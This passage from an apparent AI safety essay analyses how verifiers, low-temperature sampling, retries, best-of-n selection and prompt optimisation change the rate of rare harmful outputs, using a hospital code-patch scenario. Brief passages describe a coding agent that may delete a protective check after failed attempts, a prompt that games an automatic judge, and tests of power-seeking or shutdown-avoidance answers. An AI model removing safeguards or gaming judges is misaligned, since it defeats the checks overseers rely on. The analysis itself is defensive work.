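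Balcan and colleagues prove that a learned check can turn a generator with only a small chance of getting each next step right into one that usually gets the whole chain right. The same method works for a set of generators if at least one is competent at each step. They point out that the check can also test whether a step is safe. The proportion of bad chains that get through depends on the check's soundness errors.

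However, a check that never accepts a bad step can be very hard to learn. Suppose a learner has a million candidate rules for judging steps, one of which is correct, and after each example an expert identifies the first bad step. If the learner treats accepting a bad step and rejecting a good one as equally serious, it needs to make at most about 20 mistakes. If it must never accept a bad step, it may wrongly reject good steps as many as 999,999 times. Allowing it to accept one bad step reduces the worst case to around 1,400 mistakes. These are worst cases over all sets of rules, and some sets are much easier, but they show why a hospital might settle for a check that occasionally accepts a bad step.

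Even when every finished answer is correct, small errors in the estimated values can distort which correct answers appear. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a model writes a string of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely, and the user wants only strings without c. Exact conditioning picks a and b equally often. If the estimated value of every string ending in a is 10 per cent too high, the model picks a 52.4 per cent of the time. The total variation distance from the correct distribution is then about 13 per cent over 50 letters and about 98 per cent over 10,000. The string of 50 a's becomes ten times as likely as under exact conditioning. The probability of a harmful output made up entirely of slightly overrated steps would grow in the same way.

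A late check can be worse than an inaccurate one. If the estimate for each step depends only on the steps before it, the estimate can't help the imitator choose that step, and the imitator carries on as if there were no check. The estimate does show afterwards whether the previous step was good, which is useful if the imitator can go back.

Rohatgi and colleagues therefore let their procedure, VGB, delete steps as well as add them. From any partial answer, it randomly either adds one of the possible next steps or removes the last one. The weight for adding a step is the model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer answer, and the weight for removal is the estimated value of the current answer. If the estimate for a partial answer is too high, the procedure enters that answer too often but also backs out of it too often, and the two errors cancel. Rohatgi and colleagues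 prove that if the final check is exact and the estimates are never wrong by more than a constant factor, the distribution of finished answers approaches the exact conditional distribution. The number of moves grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, which gives around 125,000 moves for 50 steps, before constants and logarithms.

In one test, a small language model wrote test cases for Python functions. VGB produced a distribution of lengths closer to the correct one than ordinary step-by-step sampling did (an error of 70 compared with 92), but the two methods hardly differed on the other two measures. The experiments all use small models or short texts, so the evidence for long jobs is mainly the theorem. For safety, backtracking can at most restore exact conditioning and its ceiling of $\delta/p$, which already guaranteed nothing for the fifty-step job. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*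 (2026) cites earlier findings that methods relying heavily on a check's scores can favour overrated answers, so a wider search does not always improve the results.

### Beating the demonstrators by removing their mistakes

An imitator can also do better than people without anyone testing its work. If several people make different mistakes, the commonest answer among them may be right more often than any one of them. To find it, a user can lower the *temperature*, a setting $\tau$ that changes the imitator's probabilities for each choice $a$ to

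$$Q_\tau(a)=\frac{Q(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b Q(b)^{1/\tau}}.$$

At $\tau=1$, the imitator simply imitates the demonstrators. As $\tau$ approaches zero, it always makes the most likely choice, which amounts to a majority vote among the demonstrators.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training small language models to predict moves in chess games from the website Lichess. The training data contained only the text of the games, not the board or the rules. Three models learned from players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively, and each played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above the players they had learned from. The third did not exceed its players' ratings.

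Zhang and colleagues prove that the low temperature was necessary in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to answer any question, because plain imitation achieves only the average of the experts' results, which can't exceed the best expert's. In the chess games, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6 to 29.6 per cent. It raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, and that different players make different blunders.

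Zhang and colleagues explain the third model's result by suggesting that stronger players vary less. A player rated 1000 may resemble one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 who makes random mistakes. The players' moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, though three models are too few to establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues also say that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

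Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, followed this up with invented facts to control what each simulated expert knew. When 100 experts each knew a random 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80 per cent of questions correctly at low temperature, but close to 20 per cent at a temperature of 1. Low temperature makes matters worse when people share a misconception, because it favours the most common answer. If 30 per cent know the right answer and 40 per cent believe the same wrong one, a low-temperature imitator is wrong every time.

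### Combining what different people know

A model that imitates many specialists can outperform each of them without a change in temperature. Abreu and colleagues found that a model could answer nearly every question even when each expert knew only 1 per cent of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

Suppose the hospital has a database engineer and a network engineer. Each gets 95 per cent of steps right in her own field and 40 per cent in the other's, and each handles 90 per cent of the reports in her own field. An imitator trained on both engineers' work gets 89.5 per cent of steps right in either field. On a job with 25 steps of each kind, it succeeds about once in 260 attempts, while either engineer alone would succeed about once in 32 billion. The imitator's KL divergence from the pair of engineers is zero for each step, so the imitation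 guarantee holds in full, with $\delta$ as the harm rate of whoever usually handles that kind of report. The hospital has to request each step separately, because an imitator that continues one long document may infer that one engineer wrote all of it and reproduce her weaknesses too.

Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, lists noise and specialisation among five such routes. With these two, he argues, an imitator can beat the average person and even the best individual overall. To beat the best person on *every* question, it needs one of the other three:

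- **Interpolation.** The imitator combines facts that no one person knows, as when it translates between two languages that have no speaker in common.
- **Different priors.** It finds a pattern that people have missed. A model trained on astronomical records might predict the position of Venus better than the astronomers who wrote them, if a user asks it to continue the records instead of asking what astronomers believe.
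- **Tacit knowledge.** People can often recognise good work that they couldn't produce. A model that learns their judgements can search for work they would rate highly.

In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence for these three. Abreu and colleagues have since measured a modest form of interpolation. Their model correctly answered 34 per cent of questions that required facts from two different experts, compared with 20 per cent for simple guessing strategies. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60 per cent correctly.

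The imitation guarantee covers these routes much less well than it covers specialisation. Interpolation and new patterns produce answers that no demonstrator has given, so the demonstrators' record is only indirect evidence that those answers are safe. The search in the last route selects outputs by a proxy score, which has all the drawbacks of selecting a rare output. Even averaging can produce an answer that no human would give if the answers are numbers. If half the engineers wait one second before retrying a failed connection and half wait a minute, the mean is about 30 seconds, which may be a wait that none of them would use.

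### What low temperature does to rare harm

Choosing the most likely action avoids that problem, since some demonstrator must have been likely to take it. But the resulting behaviour can still differ greatly from the demonstrators'. Suppose that at each of the fifty steps the engineer makes the right choice half the time, each of ten ordinary mistakes about 5 per cent of the time, and a harmful choice 1 time in 1,000.

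| Temperature | Right choice | Harmful choice | All fifty steps right | KL over fifty steps (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in $10^{15}$ | 0 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 1 in 275,000 | 1 in 115 | 19.5 |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 1 in 60 billion | 95% | 34.3 |
| Near 0 | 100% | Never | 100% | 34.7 |

At the lowest temperature, the hospital gets a result that the engineer would achieve once in $10^{15}$ nights, and the divergence is 34.7 nats, the same as for exact conditioning. The ceiling from the density ratio cap is equally uninformative. Yet the harmful choice has disappeared, because lowering the temperature multiplies each choice's probability by a factor that is larger for more common choices, which makes rare choices rarer. Conditioning on a rare success of probability $p$ can instead multiply the probability of a rare harm by $1/p$.

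A different guarantee therefore replaces the old one. If in every situation some harmless choice is more likely than any harmful one, an imitator at a temperature near zero never makes a harmful choice. This guarantee requires no estimate of $\delta$, but it holds only if harm comes from unusual choices. Suppose the engineer takes a fresh backup before only 40 per cent of risky changes. A plain imitator would make ten such changes in a row without a backup 0.6 per cent of the time, while an imitator at low temperature would never take a backup.

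The guarantee can also fail if the imitator picks the most likely whole patch instead of choosing one step at a time. Sound patches may make up 99.9 per cent of the total probability, but this is spread over millions of wordings, each very unlikely. If a harmful patch has one standard wording with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it is the most likely single patch, so the imitator picks it.

Finally, a run without mistakes leads to unfamiliar situations. The engineer gets the first forty steps right about once in a trillion nights, so the hospital has no record of what she does next, and the imitator's most likely choice is a guess. The chess models handled unfamiliar positions well, since most positions in the middle of a game appeared only once in their training data. But a rating from 300 games mostly reflects common mistakes and would hardly change if a model made a disastrous move once in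 a million.

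## Selection that nobody counts: prompt search, regeneration and retries

Much of the selection in ordinary use is unplanned. A programmer at the hospital dislikes a patch and regenerates it. A script discards any patch that fails the tests and generates a new one. A developer tries several prompts and keeps the one that worked best. Her team adopts the highest-scoring of several configurations (combinations of model, settings and tools). Few of these people would call this sampling from a reference distribution, but each habit can make harmful patches more common, just as conditioning and best-of-$n$ can.

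| Habit | What varies | Who or what selects | Effective $p$ or $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regenerating until satisfied | Patches for one report | The programmer | $p$ = share of patches she would accept |
| Retrying until the tests pass | Patches for one report | The test program | $p$ = share of patches that pass |
| Keeping the best prompt | Prompts | The developer, from their results | $n$ = number of prompts tried |
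| Adopting the best configuration | Configurations | The highest score | $n$ = number of configurations tried |

If the programmer would accept one patch in four and stops at the first one she likes, she conditions on an event of probability 1/4, and harm becomes at most four times as likely. If she instead looks at six patches and then chooses the second, she has selected the best of six.

Developers often limit a retry loop to, say, three attempts. The limit affects how many fault reports end without a patch, but it doesn't reduce the selection on the patches that get through, as developers may assume it does. Suppose 1 draft in 100 passes the tests. A loop with three attempts gives up on 97 per cent of reports, but it still delivers only patches that pass, so each of these can be 100 times as likely among delivered patches as among drafts.

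### One patch from 600 drafts

Suppose one fault is urgent and hard to fix. The team tries ten configurations with five prompts each. For every combination, a programmer asks for a patch four times. Each request starts a loop that writes up to three drafts and returns the first that passes the tests, or the third if none does. The team then installs the patch it likes best.

That patch has competed with up to $10\times5\times4\times3=600$ drafts, although the programmer saw only four at a time. By the argument for best-of-$n$, harm is at most $600\,\delta$. In nats, the logarithms of the four counts add up:

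$$\ln10+\ln5+\ln4+\ln3=2.30+1.61+1.39+1.10=6.40.$$

If one draft in a million deletes the records, the ceiling is 0.06 per cent. With the hospital's original $\delta$ of 1 in 1,000, the exact ceiling, $1-(1-\delta)^{600}$, is 45 per cent. Any one of the four habits alone would have kept the ceiling within the tolerated 1 per cent.

The ceiling of $600\,\delta$ holds however the team chooses, even if the drafts aren't independent, but only if every prompt and configuration produces harmful drafts with probability at most $\delta$. Otherwise, the team has to add up the separate probabilities. If the limit for one of the five prompts is $10\,\delta$ instead, its 120 drafts contribute $1{,}200\,\delta$, and the ceiling rises to $1{,}680\,\delta$.

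Limiting the length of the prompts cannot replace this condition. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the number of samples limits how far best-of-$n$ can move the output distribution, but a limit on prompt length gives no useful bound of this kind, because one added line can change a model's behaviour substantially.

Retries can change the prompt too. A coding agent usually reads the error message before it tries again, so it writes its second draft from a different prompt. After several drafts have failed because of the check that protects the records, the agent may be much more likely to remove the check. The hospital therefore needs $\delta$ to hold for every attempt, whatever happened in the earlier ones.

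The count of 600 is also correct only if each loop stops after three drafts. If the loops run until a draft passes, and 1 in 50 drafts passes, each loop produces 50 drafts on average. The ceiling is then $10{,}000\,\delta$, which is 9.2 nats above $\delta$. For the patch that deletes the records, this ceiling is 1 per cent.

### Keeping the winning prompt

The team will probably also use the winning prompt and configuration for later fault reports. It did not use patches for those reports to choose the winner. So if the team knows that each of the 50 combinations causes harm with probability at most $\delta$, the same bound holds for the winner, and choosing it adds no further factor. The only factor is 12, for the drafts that the programmer and the retry loop generate for each new report.

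Often, though, the team knows only the average rate of harm across the combinations. Suppose 1 in 1,000 drafts is harmful on average, and all the harmful drafts come from one combination, which produces them 5 per cent of the time. If that combination also produces the fastest patches, because it skips checks, the team will choose it, and each later draft will be 50 times as likely to be harmful as the average draft was. A bad prompt also affects every fault report until someone replaces it, rather than just one report as a bad draft does.

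### Running many drafts without choosing among them

Generating many drafts isn't selection in itself. Suppose the hospital fixes 600 different faults and installs the first draft for each. Each patch is then harmful with probability $\delta$, as under plain imitation. If $\delta$ is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one harmful patch is again 45 per cent, but that risk is spread over 600 installed patches. If the hospital instead chooses among 600 drafts for one fault, the chance that the one installed patch is harmful can be as high as 45 per cent.

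This reasoning holds only if a draft does nothing until someone installs it. An agent with access to the live system runs commands while it works, and if it deletes the records on its second attempt, discarding that attempt doesn't restore them. With $n$ independent attempts, the chance of harm is then $1-(1-\delta)^n$, whichever attempt the hospital keeps.

Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, 2026) measured separately what coding agents gain from running many attempts and from choosing among them. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults with hidden tests. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, fixed 67.0 per cent of the faults in a single run. With eight runs, at least one patch was correct for 79.0 per cent of faults. A selector that couldn't see the hidden tests chose a correct patch for 76.4 per cent, recovering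 9.4 of the 12 points available from the extra runs. In a test on a fixed set of patches from another model, giving the selector more information about the surrounding code raised the share of the possible gain it recovered from 24 to 40 per cent.

These figures also show that $p$ differs greatly between faults. If every run had succeeded with probability 0.67 regardless of the fault, all eight runs would have failed on about 1 fault in 7,000. In fact, all eight failed on 21 per cent. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) reports more detail for a different model on the same benchmark. Single attempts succeeded 35.9 per cent of the time. All eight attempts succeeded on 18.7 per cent of the faults, and all eight failed on 46.2 per cent.

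A retry loop's effect on harm depends on $p$ for the particular fault, and the loop selects most strongly on the faults that the imitator is worst at fixing. An average pass rate can therefore be very misleading. Suppose half of the hospital's reports have a pass rate of 1 in 2 and the other half have one of 1 in 100. Harm can double on the easy reports and become 100 times as likely on the hard ones, an average factor of 51. The average pass rate is about 1 in 4, so a limit calculated from it would be a factor of only about 4.

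### How much the choice depends on luck

When a developer picks the prompt with the best score, that score usually overstates how good the prompt is, as it does when someone picks the best of several drafts. It is hard to estimate the size of this error by counting candidates if the developer writes each prompt in response to earlier results, because nobody can list the prompts she might have tried. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, instead measure how much the choice depends on the observed scores.

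Let $\phi_i$ be the measured score of prompt $i$, averaged over $m$ independent test reports, and let $\mu_i$ be its true average. Let $T$ be the prompt that the team chooses. The *mutual information* $I(T;\phi)$ is the amount, in nats, by which knowing all the measured scores reduces the uncertainty about the choice. Russo and Zou prove that

$$\left|\mathbb{E}[\phi_T-\mu_T]\right|\le\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\,I(T;\phi)}{m}},$$

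where $\sigma$ describes the spread of a single test result and is at most 0.5 for results of pass or fail.

The proof compares the distribution of a prompt's score when the team chooses that prompt with the score's overall distribution. Shifting the average score by a given amount requires a minimum KL divergence between these distributions, as in the earlier limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ on any policy's gain. The average of these divergences over the possible choices is at most the mutual information.

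Suppose the team tests its 50 combinations on 100 old fault reports. If it decided beforehand which one to use, the mutual information is zero and the score is unbiased. If all 50 are equally good and the team takes the top scorer, the mutual information is $\ln50$, or 3.91 nats, and the winner's pass rate overstates its true rate by at most 14 percentage points on average. (With independent, normally distributed errors and a true pass rate of 50 per cent, the average overstatement is about 11 points.) The limit is lower when one combination is clearly better than the rest. If it wins 95 per cent of the time, the mutual information is at most 0.39 nats and the limit falls to 4.4 points.

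This approach also covers a search in which each step depends on earlier results, because the information from successive steps adds up. Suppose a developer revises a prompt 20 times, and each time learns only whether the new version passed more of the 100 tests. She learns at most $\ln2$ nats each time and 13.9 nats in total, so the limit is 26 points. If she also reads the failed tests, she can learn far more at each step. Russo and Zou suggest adding random noise to the scores she sees. With the right amount of noise, the typical error grows with the fourth root of the number of questions she asks, whereas without noise it can grow with the square root.

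The theorem bounds the average bias over many repetitions, not the error in one particular search. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (2016) shows how to turn a limit on mutual information into a correction for significance tests. The theorem also requires test results without heavy tails, but *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) extends the method to heavier tails by replacing mutual information with other measures of dependence. Finally, the bound can be much higher than the actual bias. If a team uses one prompt's score as a random number to pick among unrelated prompts, the mutual information is large but the bias is zero.

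For the hospital, the main limitation is that the theorem concerns errors in a score and gives only a weak bound on rare harm. We can apply it to harm by scoring each draft 1 if it is harmful and 0 otherwise. For the choice among 600 drafts, with $\delta$ at one in a million, even the tightest valid $\sigma$ gives an upper bound of 68 per cent on the probability of harm, whereas counting the drafts gave a bound of 0.06 per cent. Mutual information is an average of logarithms, so it has the same weakness as KL divergence.

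### What prompt optimisers report and what they gain

Developers can also automate the search with a prompt optimiser, a program that has a language model rewrite a prompt, scores each version on a set of test items and keeps the better ones. *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2025) examined why the scoring helps on one reasoning task. Scoring might stop bad rewrites from replacing a good prompt, or it might provide more chances to find a better one. Checking a single rewrite before adopting it was not significantly better than adopting every rewrite unchecked, but choosing among five was. This suggests that the optimiser worked mainly by selection on that task.

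An optimiser's own scores therefore overstate its progress. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this overstatement for GEPA, a widely studied optimiser, by testing its chosen prompts on 600 new items. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) used GEPA on a research agent, then tested the result on 500 tasks about unrelated topics. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a prompt search for a model that checks clinical notes. The table compares gains on the items used for selection with gains on new items, in percentage points or hundredths of the maximum reward.

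| Source and task | Items used for selection | Reported gain | Gain on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, classifying questions | 16 | 38.8 | 19.2 |
| Hu and Tang, classifying bank queries | 16 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| Hu and Tang, school mathematics | 16 | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* | 24 | 20.2 | 7.9 |
| Mitra and Mahmud, average of 17 runs | 14 to 32 | 7.9 | 5.2 |
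| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | 20 | 5 to 7 | None detected |

The search on research tasks compared only seven candidates, so a large bias doesn't require a large search if there are few test items.

Hu and Tang also ran simpler loops in which a small language model rewrote its own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, it wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version. With 16 test items, the final score exceeded the accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Each round has five possible outcomes, so it reveals at most $\ln5$ nats about the test items. Over 20 rounds, Russo and Zou's theorem would allow an excess of 100 points with 16 items and 25 points with 256. The measured excess is far smaller, perhaps partly because later rewrites rarely beat an overrated prompt. Hu and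 Tang did not isolate this effect.

Using more test items improved the real results on one task but not on another. Stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not improve the final prompts. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites after the first one made the prompt worse, so running the loop for longer may mostly create more chances for a prompt to score well by luck.

A new prompt can also change many individual answers while hardly changing the total score. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's tests, which had 49 legal questions, the optimised prompt corrected 8 wrong answers and made 9 correct ones wrong. The score fell by only one question, but about a third of the outcomes changed. So the hospital can't assume that $\delta$ stays the same when a new prompt scores about as well as the old one.

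The optimiser may also find wording that exploits a flaw in the score. In one case that Wahi reports, a revised prompt raised the share of explanations that an automatic judge approved from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The prompt adopted vocabulary that the judge tended to approve, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

The hospital needs every prompt to satisfy $\delta$, but it can't test each one often enough to observe a rare harm. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how bad the worst of many prompts will be. For each prompt in a small sample, they find the *elicitation probability*, which is the probability that the model's output shows a given behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific piece of text, they can compute this probability from the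 model's predictions without waiting for the text to appear.

They then convert each elicitation probability $p_e$ into a score, $\psi=-\ln(-\ln p_e)$. Among the most dangerous prompts, this score tends to rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the hospital samples 1,000 prompts and finds that the worst 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-6}$, and the worst 0.1 per cent at least $10^{-4}$. A tenfold increase in the number of prompts has multiplied the exponent by two thirds. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of about $10^{-2.7}$, or 1 in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about $10^{-1.8}$, or 1 in 60, even though the worst prompt in the hospital's sample had a probability of only about 1 in 10,000.

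In tests of misuse, Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also generated 100,000 *system prompts*, standing instructions that give a model a role, such as a sales or medical assistant. They asked a model with these instructions multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding a shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were wrong by 0.05 on average. Multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model would do in practice, but the experiment shows how to look for ordinary prompts with an unusually high $\delta$.

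A forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts covers whichever of those prompts the hospital later chooses. It doesn't cover prompts from a different source, such as an optimiser's rewrites, which respond to the scores. The forecasts also depend on only ten prompts from the sample, and about a third of the forecasts in the misuse tests were too low. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests that its sampling method could provide more accurate elicitation probabilities for such forecasts.

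Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, consider many attempts at the same task instead of many prompts. They note that repeated sampling raises the rate at which people find safety failures as well as the rate at which models solve problems. Their method estimates how success probabilities vary across tasks, then uses that estimate to predict the share of tasks with at least one success in $k$ attempts. It assumes that each attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so it doesn't apply to agents that learn from their error messages.

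### What a log of attempts must record

A log can replace the separate calculations for each habit with one ratio. Suppose each draft is harmful with probability at most $\delta$, whatever came before it. The expected number of harmful drafts in a year is then at most $\delta$ times the expected number of drafts, and the hospital can't install more harmful patches than the imitator writes. Over a long period, therefore,

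$$\text{share of installed patches that are harmful}\;\le\;\delta\times\frac{\text{drafts written}}{\text{patches installed}}.$$

This covers any mixture of retries, regeneration and ranking, even if people decide as they go when to stop. If the hospital installs 100 patches a year from 4,000 drafts, harm is at most 40 times as common as under plain imitation. With $\delta$ at 1 in 1,000, that upper bound is 4 per cent, which is over the hospital's limit even though nobody planned any selection.

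The log has to include the drafts for reports that ended without a patch. In the earlier example, where 1 draft in 100 passes and the loop stops after three, a log of successful searches would show about two drafts per patch, while the true ratio is 100. For each draft, the hospital should record:

- the fault report, prompt, model and settings, and whether the model had seen the results of earlier attempts
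- the test result or score, and who or what accepted or rejected the draft
- whether the draft ran on the live system before someone discarded it.

For each choice of prompt or configuration, it should also record every alternative anyone tried, which test items they used, and how often they had used those items before. Mitra and Mahmud's optimiser already records much of this, including each version of the prompt and the outcome on each item. Some of the history may be unavailable. For example, a prompt from a public guide may be the best of thousands that strangers tried, in which case the hospital can't count the alternatives and has to test the prompt itself.

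The hospital needs items that played no part in the search to find out how much the search gained. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* recommends testing the original prompt on such items before the search begins, and adopting a new prompt only if it does better on them. In an earlier search under a looser rule, the researchers had accepted a prompt that later gave 21.9 per cent false alarms on new data. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes evaluating the whole procedure, including the size of the search, instead of only the combination it selects. The hospital would then measure how well "try 50 combinations and keep the best" works on new fault reports.

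Hu and Tang tested the first and the current prompt on 64 unused items, which added a tenth to the work of a search with 16 selection items. This removed the average bias from the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The test can reveal a badly inflated score, but it provides little evidence about safety, since 64 clean patches show only that $\delta$ is probably below about 5 per cent.
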